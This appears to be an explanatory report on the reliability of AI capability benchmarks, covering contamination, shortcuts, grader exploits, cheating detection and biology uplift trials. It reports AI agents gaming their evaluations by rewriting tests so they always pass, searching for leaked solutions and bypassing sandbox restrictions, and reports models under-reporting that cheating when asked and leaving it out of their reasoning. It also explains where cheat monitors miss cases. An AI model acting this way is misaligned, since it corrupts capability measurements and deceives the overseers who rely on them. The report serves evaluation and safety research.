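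To find writing errors, a model checks each question against 19 rules from education, one at a time. Each prompt defines one rule and gives three examples that break it and three that don't. Some rules concern clues to the answer, such as grammar that fits only one option, and others concern unclear wording or questions with more than one right answer.

Balepur and colleagues compared the tool's verdicts with human labels. These are the results for the best judge on each check:

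| Check | Agreement with people | Agreement from always giving the more common verdict | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 71% | 54% | 0.44 |
| Shortcuts | 82% | 64% | 0.61 |
| Writing errors | 82% | 74% | 0.53 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement. By this measure, the tool is useful but far from reliable. When it flagged a question as contaminated, it was right 86% of the time, but the published scores imply that it missed about 44% of the questions that people found online. It missed some partly because Google returns fewer search results to programs than to people.

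The 82% for shortcuts is weaker evidence than it seems, because the human labellers judged only whether the guessed question matched the real one, not whether the options contained a usable clue. A model that knows which of four statements about whales is true may answer correctly without guessing the question, and the tool would then wrongly report a shortcut. The tool would miss a real shortcut if a model picked the longest option and then guessed the question correctly. Like any choices-only test, it also misses clues that depend on the question.

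Balepur and colleagues ran the tool on up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 general benchmarks. Shortcuts were much rarer than choices-only scores suggest. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, choices-only accuracy was 83%, but the tool found shortcuts in only 6% of the questions. The highest rate on any benchmark was 23%. Some of the 405 shortcut questions in WMDP may likewise be sound.

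Other flaws were more common. The tool found 47% of the TruthfulQA questions online, and every HellaSwag question it checked broke at least two writing rules. Benchmarks made from student exams had fewer writing errors than those written by crowdworkers or generated by models, but more of their questions were online, often on study sites.

Ten models averaged 81% on the questions that the tool found online and 76% on the rest, although the online questions may have been easier. The models scored 75% on questions with two or more writing errors and 83% on the others. They scored 77% both on questions with shortcuts and on those without. Removing the questions with two or more writing errors moved some models two places up or down the ranking, while removing the questions with shortcuts did not change the ranking. Construct-irrelevant difficulty was therefore a bigger problem than shortcuts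 on these benchmarks. That may not hold for tests of hazardous knowledge, which the audit did not include.

Editing a flawed test can introduce new flaws. MMLU-Pro used a language model to write extra wrong options for MMLU questions, and the share of questions with an option marked wrong that was actually right rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes when it emits certain particles. The right answer is "zero", but the model added "does not change" as a wrong option. Balepur and colleagues asked three models to correct the writing errors in TruthfulQA. The share of questions with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the questions gained a new error. Evaluators therefore need to screen a test again after repairing it.

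Screening a private test of hazardous knowledge is harder, because the evaluator would have to send the questions to Google and several AI companies. Running an open-weight model on the evaluator's own computers would avoid this but would be somewhat less accurate. Balepur and colleagues recommend the open-weight model Command R for finding writing errors, and it had a kappa of 0.38 on that check.

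### Testing the environment and the scoring program

A hacking test needs a target, tools and a scoring program as well as a question, so an evaluator has more to check. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) contains a checklist for this purpose, covering task validity, outcome validity and how developers report results. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the skill being tested. Outcome validity means that the scoring program reports success only when the agent has completed the task.

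If an agent can capture the flag by copying it from a walkthrough, without using the skill being tested, the test lacks task validity. When GPT-4o flooded a server instead of exploiting its vulnerability, the scoring program wrongly recorded a success, so the test lacked outcome validity.

A reviewer using the checklist goes through a benchmark's code, tasks and documentation and gives a point for each item the benchmark satisfies. Zhu and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, problems with outcome validity in seven, and gaps in how results were reported in all ten. The checklist can't reveal a problem that its items don't cover or that the reviewer overlooks, so the researchers also ran experiments to measure the effects of the flaws they found.

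**Trivial agents.** A simple way to look for shortcuts is to run an agent that can't have the skill being tested. Zhu and colleagues did this on the airline section of τ-bench, where an agent acts as a customer service representative. In 38% of the tasks, the customer asks for something the rules don't allow, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the booking records unchanged. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38%, ahead of a GPT-4o agent at 35%.

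A trivial agent's score gives evaluators a baseline for judging other scores, like the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. Its passes also show which tasks need repair. But each trivial agent tests for only one kind of shortcut. A do-nothing agent would have failed the CVE-Bench tasks that GPT-4o passed by flooding the server. An agent that only sent random data would have exposed that shortcut, but neither agent would have found a published walkthrough.

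**Leaked solutions.** Evaluators can also search for solutions in everything the agent can reach, including files, software history and websites. KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics processors, left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them. In SWE-Lancer, a test based on paid programming jobs, the agent could replace the tests of its work with ones that always passed, scoring 100% without doing any of the jobs. A search can't detect solutions that a model memorised in training, and it may miss one that someone posts online later.

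The checklist also recommends writing a program that solves each task automatically, to show that the task is possible and that the scoring program accepts a correct solution. If agents fail the easy tasks in trial runs, those tasks may be impossible, and if they pass only the hard tasks, those may contain shortcuts. In OSWorld, a test of using a desktop computer, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section had stopped working because the websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points.

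Trial runs also led to the correction described earlier for CVE-Bench's forbidden-server tasks. The other correction, for the database tasks, came from a checklist item on whether the final state really shows success. Zhu and colleagues report that the checklist reduced overestimation on CVE-Bench by 33%. Like the 32.5% given earlier, this figure probably doesn't refer to the benchmark's total score.

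**Deliberate attacks on the grader.** *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to find and exploit loopholes in a benchmark. The agent reads the benchmark's code to find where the scoring program relies on anything a test-taker could change. It then checks for eight classes of flaw, such as solutions stored with the test or a lack of separation between the test-taker and the scoring program. Finally, it writes an exploit, a program designed to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The exploit can use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

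BenchJack outputs a list of flaws and a measured score for the exploit, which shows that the flaws are real. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, a nine-line file changed every test result to a pass. Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, so one benchmark-wide flaw could matter more than dozens of single-task flaws.

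Most of the ten benchmarks cover ordinary programming and computer use. One of the ten, MLE-Bench, tests the ability to build machine-learning systems, which is relevant to AI self-improvement, one of the areas in which OpenAI assesses models for danger. OpenAI reported MLE-Bench results in the system card for its o1 model.

Wang and colleagues then had a second agent repair each benchmark. The repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones. Only four of the repairs reduced the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. On those four benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share to below 10%, and to zero on two of them. The other benchmarks had problems that only a redesign would fix, such as running the agent and the scoring program in the same process.

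A result of zero means that BenchJack found no more exploits, but a stronger attacker still might. Even where BenchJack gets a near-perfect result, models may have earned their published scores without cheating, because a model trying to do the task may never look for the loophole. Evaluators therefore also need to examine what the model did.

### Reviewing transcripts with several models

CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand. Reading a small sample would not have been enough, because successful cheating can be rare. If it occurs in 0.3% of runs, an evaluator who reads 50 randomly chosen transcripts has an 86% chance of finding none (0.997⁵⁰).

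CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the tool that the centre built instead. For each run, three language models receive the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a rubric. The rubric lists known ways of cheating on that benchmark, with examples of what does and does not count, and has an "other" category for anything unexpected. Each model rates its confidence that the agent cheated from 1 to 10, explains why and points to the relevant messages. CAISI reported detections with an average rating of at least 5.

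The tool would report a run rated 9, 7 and 2 (an average of 6) but not one rated 9, 2 and 2 (an average of 4.3), even though the 9 indicates near certainty. Averaging reduces the effect of one model's mistakes, but it can discard a case that only one model detected.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* advises evaluators to start with reviewer models that flag too much, such as every internet search. People can dismiss the false alarms and use them to refine the rubric, but they may never see a case that the reviewers missed. Disagreements between the reviewer models were also useful because they often revealed unclear rules.

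The reviewers were much more reliable when they had information about the intended solution. Designers of capture-the-flag tasks hide flags in many places, and a reviewer that doesn't know where the flag should be can mistake an honest solution for a shortcut. CAISI also found fewer false alarms after it stated the rules more clearly in its instructions to the agents.

### AISI's study of five models

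In its July 2026 study, AISI used a single language model as a monitor to look for attempted cheating in its hacking tests. The monitor read each run's actions and any available reasoning, then labelled both individual actions and the run as a whole. As described earlier, AISI counts actions outside a task's scope or against an explicit rule as cheating. No prompt told the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

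| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs, so its margin of error is about 3 percentage points. If the other models had a similar number of runs, chance could explain the differences between the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview.

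AISI found no clear link between capability and attempted cheating. The rate fell and then rose across successive OpenAI models, and the more capable of the two Anthropic models attempted it less often. Five models from two companies are too few to rule out a modest trend. OpenAI's models mostly tried to cheat by attacking systems outside the exercise or searching the internet for solutions, while Anthropic's more often bypassed the restrictions on their own environment.

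AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. They did not consistently acknowledge their attempts, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They often acknowledged the action but described it as allowed, so some may have misunderstood the rules. Either way, an evaluator who relied on their answers would have missed many attempts.

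The models' written reasoning did not reliably reveal cheating either. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the prohibited action in 40% of cases. Opus 4.7, which sets its own reasoning length, wrote none in 87% of cases. In other cases a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it excluded both models from this part of the study.

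The rates in the table are lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. AISI measured how often the monitor missed cases that people had already identified, but did not adjust the rates for missed attempts. Calling the rates lower bounds also assumes that the monitor raised few false alarms, and AISI had revised it several times to reduce them. The rates also include failed attempts, so they do not measure how much cheating would have raised the models' scores.

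### Why few detections don't mean few shortcuts

A detector's false-negative rate, the share of real cases it misses, can be high even for a strong model. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested detectors on 517 human-checked transcripts covering 54 types of shortcut in programming tasks. GPT-5.2 detected 45% of the shortcuts when it judged each transcript alone, a false-negative rate of 55%. When it could compare several transcripts, it detected 63%.

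Suppose that agents take a shortcut in 20 of 1,000 runs, and an evaluator screens every transcript with a detector that has a false-negative rate of 55%. The detector finds 9 of the 20. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the 980 runs without a shortcut, it adds about 20 false alarms. People then read the 29 flagged transcripts, dismiss the false alarms and confirm the 9 real cases. The evaluator reports a shortcut rate of 0.9%, when the true rate is 2%. Human review can't recover the 11 missed cases, because nobody reads the other 971 transcripts.

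An evaluator who knows the false-negative rate can correct for it:

estimated number of shortcuts = confirmed cases ÷ (1 − false-negative rate)

If a detector misses 55% of shortcuts, 9 confirmed cases imply about 20 shortcuts in total (9 ÷ 0.45). If it misses 90%, the same 9 cases imply about 90. Finding no shortcuts doesn't prove that there were none. If agents took three, a detector that misses 55% of shortcuts would miss all three about 17% of the time, assuming its misses are independent.

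In practice, evaluators can estimate a detector's false-negative rate only from shortcuts that somebody has already recognised. The detector may find most of those and still miss nearly every case of a new kind. Its misses are then not independent, and a shortcut count corrected using that rate will be too low.

In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues built a tool that groups similar transcripts and then has an agent investigate the groups. With it, they found nearly four times as many examples of cheating on Cybench as previous audits had. They also found that the software behind the top-ranked entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, had been giving the model files with answers in them. When they replaced the affected results with those of another entry that used the same model, the top entry's score fell from 81.8% to 71.7%,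 which would have ranked it 14th.

Audits of Cybench have found very different rates of cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, reported that at least 0.3% of CAISI's runs had passed by cheating. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 of the tasks and found signs of cheating in 78 of 210 passes, or 37%. Those 78 passes were 15% of all 506 runs, which is the figure comparable with CAISI's.

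Part of the difference may come from more thorough detection. Kouremetis and colleagues first had one language model judge each transcript, but found that it missed signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111. They therefore added a program that searched for suspicious commands and search terms, had the model reconsider cases where it and the program disagreed, and gave the cases that remained unclear to a person.

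But missed cases could explain the whole difference only if CAISI's tool had missed about 98% of them. The two audits also tested different models and counted different things. Kouremetis and colleagues gave their agents a web search tool and counted any search that named the competition or the task, even if it turned up nothing useful. CAISI counted only cases where cheating had produced the pass. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that instructions against cheating may have lowered the rates in earlier audits, but this can't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI's Cybench instructions did not forbid looking up solutions.

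A sign of cheating in a successful run doesn't show that the model needed to cheat. Kouremetis and colleagues repeated the test with an instruction to solve the tasks legitimately. The 21 models with usable results under both conditions passed 205 tasks without the instruction and 204 with it, while passes with no sign of cheating rose from 130 to 174. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks without the instruction, but only two with no sign of cheating, so Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated fivefold. With the instruction, it passed 11, nine of them with no sign of cheating. An evaluator who only removed the suspect passes from the first test would have credited GPT-5.4 with two tasks, although it could apparently solve at least nine without cheating.

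## Test formats with fewer shortcuts, and checks against real tasks

Test designers can choose a format in which a given shortcut no longer works, rather than searching a test for flaws one by one. Candidates taking the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) must judge every statement in a question, which cuts the success rate of random guessing from 25% to about 6% or less. Even a sound test of knowledge does not show whether the model would help someone do the work. In 2025, researchers gave 77 novices in a laboratory access to models that had scored well on such tests. Four of them (5%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 novices (7%) who had only the internet.

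### What each redesign removes and adds

| Redesign | Shortcut it removes | Error it may add |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended answers | Clues in the options, elimination and working backwards | The grader may misjudge an answer, or the rubric may leave out a valid one |
| Several correct statements | Most lucky guesses | One slip loses the whole question |
| Paired questions | Some lucky guesses, if a point requires both answers | Models may mix up two questions that they could answer separately |
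| "None of the above" | Recognising the right answer, on questions where it is missing | Models may suspect a trick |
| Fresh private tasks | Looking up or recalling a solution | Tests may be small, and outsiders can't check them for flaws |

World-Class Bio (WCB), the open-ended biology test, has 96 questions. SecureBio grades answers with a rubric that lists points an answer must contain and points it must not. Without the prohibited points, a model could earn marks by mentioning everything that might be relevant.

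Reflection AI had three models grade WCB answers by majority vote. All three were among the 13 models being compared, so a model could have gained an advantage by grading its own answers leniently, but only if a second grader voted the same way. A rubric can also be too narrow. On one of ABC-Bench's DNA tasks, scores depended on whether a model used a strategy that the rubric covered. Beam often proposed other strategies and got little or no credit for them, but nobody tested in a laboratory whether they would have worked.

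Adding "none of the above" only partly prevents shortcuts. If the right answer is missing from only a quarter of the questions, as in the experiment by Raman and colleagues, a model can still recognise it in the rest. A random guess still succeeds 25% of the time.

### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

VCT has 322 questions on practical virology, with a focus on working out why a laboratory experiment has gone wrong. SecureBio left out both general molecular biology and openly hazardous material.

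Each question lists between four and ten statements, and several can be correct. A candidate gets the point only by selecting every correct statement and no incorrect one. For example, a harmless question might ask why bread dough did not rise and list dead yeast, too much salt, a cold kitchen and a blue mixing bowl. A candidate who selects the yeast and the salt but misses the cold kitchen scores zero.

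With *n* statements, a candidate who tosses a coin for each one gets them all right with probability:

P = (1/2)ⁿ

This is 1 in 16 (6.25%) for four statements and 1 in 1,024 (0.1%) for ten.

A model can still use clues in the wording, but it gains fewer marks from them. Suppose these clues let a model that knows no virology judge 70% of statements correctly. If its errors are independent, it will judge all five statements in a question correctly 17% of the time (0.7⁵), compared with 3% by guessing at random. That 17% is still below the 25% expected from random guessing on an ordinary four-option question.

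Results from untrained people suggest that VCT contains few clues that people can use. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave VCT questions to people from fields such as English and philosophy, who scored 5.1% with the internet but no AI. The test resembles the North Carolina experiment with office staff and has the same weakness, because only ten people took part and a model may spot clues that people miss.

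The format heavily penalizes partial knowledge, especially when a question has many statements. A model that judges 90% of statements correctly would score 66% on four-statement questions (0.9⁴) but only 35% on ten-statement questions (0.9¹⁰).

Exact-match scoring also widens the gaps between candidates. The experts scored about 22% on VCT and GPT-6.2 Astra about 61%. If every question had seven statements and errors were independent, the experts would be judging 81% of statements correctly and the model 93%. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted how many statements a candidate would have to add or remove to reach the right answer, which gives credit for near misses.

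Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows how much lower scores can be when questions have several right answers. Its private test of biological knowledge has 200 questions with one right answer and 100 with several. Four models scored between 69.5% and 76.5% on the first set and between 28.7% and 42.2% on the second, and they ranked in the same order on both. If the single-answer questions had four options each, removing lucky guesses would explain only 8–10 points of the 31–41 point drop. The rest could come from stricter scoring, clues in the single-answer questions or harder material, since the two sets contain different questions.

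Scoring programs can also misread answers. Some models copied a dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, and the scoring program treated those answers as missing. Reflection AI corrected this by removing the sign before scoring.

### Expert baselines and recent scores

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues. Many answered only questions in their own specialties.

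SecureBio has since built two more multiple-response tests modeled on VCT. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine laboratory methods, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers work with pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. The table gives scores for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol (which SecureBio tested later), and Beam.

| Test | Format | Experts | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Beam |
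|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, with images | Multiple response | about 22% | 52.0% | about 54% | – |
| VCT-v2, text only | Multiple response | 21.1% | – | – | 52% |
| MBCT | Multiple response | 33% | 56.2% | about 60% | 48.5% |
| HPCT | Multiple response | 31% | 64.7% | – | 61% |
| WCB | Open-ended | 14% | 53.2% | about 68% | 37.9% |

(The WCB score for GPT-5.5 leaves out refusals, while Beam's counts them as wrong.)

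The models beat the experts on every test. WCB is the most informative test about shortcuts because it has no answer options, so GPT-5.6 Sol's lead there can't come from clues in the options. But WCB tests rarer knowledge than VCT, so it can't show how GPT-5.6 Sol got its VCT score.

Beam's VCT score comes from 107 of the 279 questions in the second version. Reflection AI left out the other 172, which require images. Meta likewise used only the 101 text questions from the original version. A text-only score does not test whether a model can interpret what a virologist sees, which is part of what VCT is meant to measure. Messick would call this construct under-representation. The score could overstate a model's usefulness in the laboratory if the model reads images poorly, or understate it if the model reads them well.

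### What happened when researchers paired WMDP questions

Ivanov and Volkov (2025), in *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, gave eight models the biology questions from WMDP two at a time and asked them to reply with two digits, one for each answer. The models scored lower than they had on single questions, by between 1.2% (Mistral Large) and 31.6% (GPT-4o mini). These are relative falls, so a 10% fall would take a score from 80% to 72%.

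Less successful guessing can't explain the drops in score. The researchers calculated them question by question, so a model that guessed would still have got a quarter of the questions right. Its chance of getting a point would have fallen to 1 in 16 only if it had needed to answer both questions in a pair correctly. Pairing the questions also left the clues in the answer options in place.

Added confusion is the better explanation. Training on paired chemistry questions reduced the fall on paired biology questions from 31.6% to 23.7% for GPT-4o mini and from 8.5% to 5.3% for GPT-4o. Practice with the format therefore removed between a quarter and two-fifths of the fall. The cause of the rest is less clear. Showing the models four worked examples made no significant difference.

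Ivanov and Volkov also tried a version in which each of 16 options combined an answer to the first question with an answer to the second. Scores fell by 11–36%. In another experiment, they added city names as wrong options, such as Delhi for a question about body cavities. Anyone who understood the question would rule these out, yet going from four options to ten lowered scores by 9–13%.

The researchers propose these changes to make old tests hard again. In a dangerous capability evaluation, a harder test is useful only if its scores track the dangerous skill more closely, and here the scores seem to have fallen mostly because of difficulty unrelated to that skill. An evaluator who switched to paired questions could greatly underestimate how much biology GPT-4o mini knew. The study did not test reasoning models, which the researchers expected to cope better.

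### Private replacement tasks

Meta wrote 12 templates for private hacking exercises. It can use them to generate many versions that arrange the target program's memory differently, so a memorised attack that depended on one arrangement would fail on another.

Four open-weight models, with ten attempts at each task, each solved one or two of Meta's 12 exercises (8–17%). They each solved 7 to 11 of the 40 public Cybench tasks (18–28%). Meta's exercises may be harder, as may OpenAI's newer browser exploits. With only 12 exercises, solving one more or one fewer also changes a model's score by more than 8 percentage points.

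For biology, Meta's experts chose 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones in the relevant ways, wrote 60 laboratory protocols for them and turned these into 400 multiple-choice questions. This lets a company test whether a model understands the methods without writing down a procedure for a dangerous pathogen. But keeping the questions private doesn't remove clues in the answer options, and it prevents outside researchers from running a choices-only test.

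### Trials in which novices worked with AI

The largest human uplift study in a laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), who ran it with the non-profit Active Site. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

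Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and included irrelevant materials in the inventory. The AI group used the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group succeeded and five in the other group did, which made the AI group 0.79 times as likely to succeed. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI greatly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about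 a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, the share of participants who reached the step was larger in the AI group. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

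The trial by Zhang and colleagues took place entirely on computers and found a much larger effect. The ten people without science backgrounds took written tests, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks and used models about as old as those in the laboratory trial.

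AI raised overall accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. On VCT, novices with AI scored 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%. The exception was a long virology task, on which novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. All the novices had received the key scientific paper for that task, so the models may have had little to add.

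This trial isn't an outside check on the tests, because it used the same tests to measure success. If a model chooses the right statements because of clues and a novice copies its answer, the novice's score rises too. Some participants also found questions from two of the public tests posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those tests early.

Reflection AI ran a smaller trial with newer models in 2026. Twenty people without science backgrounds each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans, but nobody tried them out. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total.

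Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial had no internet-only group, so it can't measure how much either model helped. But the zeros show that access to a model with strong test scores was not enough for most of these novices to produce even part of a workable plan in five hours. Beam had scored 61% on HPCT, almost twice the experts' 31%.

### Did high test scores predict real help?

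Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their scores on VCT and ProtocolQA. A METR (2026) post by a co-author of the trial reports that one of the models, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. Such scores suggested that the AI group would do well.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's outcome. Hong and colleagues give the forecast as 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The AI group's actual success rate was 5%, far below the 27% forecast. But the forecast implied that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, and that ratio lies inside the trial's confidence interval. The trial shows that AI did not make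 novices competent at the whole sequence, but it doesn't rule out that AI doubled a small chance of success.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that AI may help more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. The results of both large trials are consistent with this, although the trials differed in how they measured success as well as in setting. There are three ways to explain why models that do so well on tests helped so little in the laboratory.

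Shortcuts in the tests may have caused the scores to overstate the models' knowledge. If so, the models should have given poor advice when novices asked open questions. They often did on DNA assembly, where they recommended wrong sequences and materials. The AI group ordered its first materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to order the right ones. Still, shortcuts are unlikely to explain most of the VCT scores, because guessing earns little on that test, novices did poorly without AI, and later models do well on open-ended questions. Shortcuts could matter more for ProtocolQA, which was originally multiple-choice.

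The tests may also have left out skills that the work requires. A written question can't test whether someone can keep cells uncontaminated or pipette accurately, and most questions take minutes while the trial took weeks. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique that is hard to describe. This omission may also explain the wrong DNA sequences, if designing a real assembly takes knowledge that the tests barely covered.

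Finally, people may have struggled to get good help from models that could have given it. The best evidence comes from the computer-based trial, in which the model and the assisted novices took the same test. On MBCT, a model working alone scored 49.2%, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. The test required no laboratory skill, so much of that gap probably reflects how people used the models. Some of it may also have arisen because novices chose weaker models or didn't paste in statements containing clues the model could have used.

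In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the work included judging cells by eye. Participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is weak evidence that better use would not have improved results, because the comparison was not randomised and people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

Evaluators could separate the three explanations by testing each stage on its own. Experts could grade the advice the models gave during a trial. If the advice was poor, evaluators could ask the models the original test questions again without the answer options, to see whether the high scores had depended on those options. If the advice was good, experienced laboratory staff could try following it. If they succeeded, that would show that the novices lacked either practical skill or the ability to use what they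 were told.

There is already some evidence about that last stage. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that a research team validated AI-written protocols in real laboratories. The robot programs described earlier, which o4-mini-high wrote, assembled DNA in all three experiments. For some tasks, then, a model's instructions work when a skilled person or a machine carries them out. An attacker with laboratory training might therefore gain more from a model than the novices did, but neither large trial tested this.

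Trials can also underestimate how much a model could help people in general. METR points out that a trial measures a model's ability combined with its users' skill, and users may improve or get better tools built on the same model. Time is a bigger obstacle to running more trials than money. Setting up the laboratory trial took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, between the estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, the set of biology tests that includes ProtocolQA. METR's post proposes running a trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release.

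## What over-estimates and under-estimates do to safety decisions

Before releasing a model, a developer uses test results to decide whether it has reached a capability threshold. Shortcuts can make a harmless model appear to have reached one, and difficulty unrelated to the capability being tested can hide a real capability. Underestimating a capability is usually the worse error, because a missed threat can do far more harm than needless safeguards. Inflated scores can also lead developers to dismiss real warnings or reject safeguards that work.

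### How developers rule a capability in or out

Safety frameworks typically pair each threshold with safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimise the risks of a model that reaches the High level before deploying it. At the Critical level, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

A developer rules a capability in when it concludes that the model has reached the threshold, and rules it out when it concludes that the model has not. A developer that can do neither may make a precautionary classification, which means applying the safeguards as if the model had reached the threshold.

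Anthropic's policy has become less mechanical. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pause development if it could not put the right safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A February 2026 rewrite added regular reports on the risk from all its deployed models (Anthropic, 2026, version history). The company still checks new models against thresholds. CB-1 covers significant help to people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers replacing the rare experts a team would need to develop new ones.

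OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, both from September 2026, show how these decisions work in practice. Both companies set reference scores for many of their tests, often based on how well human experts did.

| Model | Threshold | Main evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | High, biology and chemistry | Above the reference score on three of four tests | Treated as reached, as a precaution |
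| GPT-6 Astra | Critical, biology and chemistry | Below the reference score on all four tests | Ruled out |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Strong test results, and successful attacks on a real browser and operating system | Ruled in |
| GPT-6 Astra | High, AI self-improvement | Below the reference score on debugging research experiments | Ruled out |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1 | Above the reference score on two of three kinds of test | Treated as reached, as a precaution |
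| Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-2 | Above a reference score on both tests, but experts found serious weaknesses | Ruled out |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Automated AI research | Not close to replacing research staff, and no sustained doubling in the pace of progress | Ruled out |

Anthropic did not always treat a high score as proof of a dangerous capability. Mythos 5.1 exceeded a reference score on both automated tests for CB-2, but Anthropic considers such tests "necessary but not sufficient" and gave more weight to expert judgment. It had stopped running its old automated tests for AI research because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them.

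Ruling capabilities out has become harder. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out AI research capabilities required more subjective assessments than it would like. In June, it called its decision that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

OpenAI's four tests for the High level in biology show how a precautionary classification can depend on scoring. The company reports each score as marked, and again with every refusal counted as a success:

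| Test | Reference score | Score as marked | Refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, four options | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench, open-ended | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Counting refusals as successes changes the result only on the tacit-knowledge test, which covers skills people usually learn through practice. The percentages correspond to 38 right answers and 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers out of 60. Astra would have needed to get 10 of those 16 right to reach 80%, which is plausible because it got 38 of the other 44 right (86%).

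Clues in the answer options could have raised that score. They can't explain the result on TroubleshootingBench, which has no answer options and where Astra beat the reference score even as marked. The case for treating Astra as High therefore doesn't depend on one format.

### What a pass or a failure says about a model

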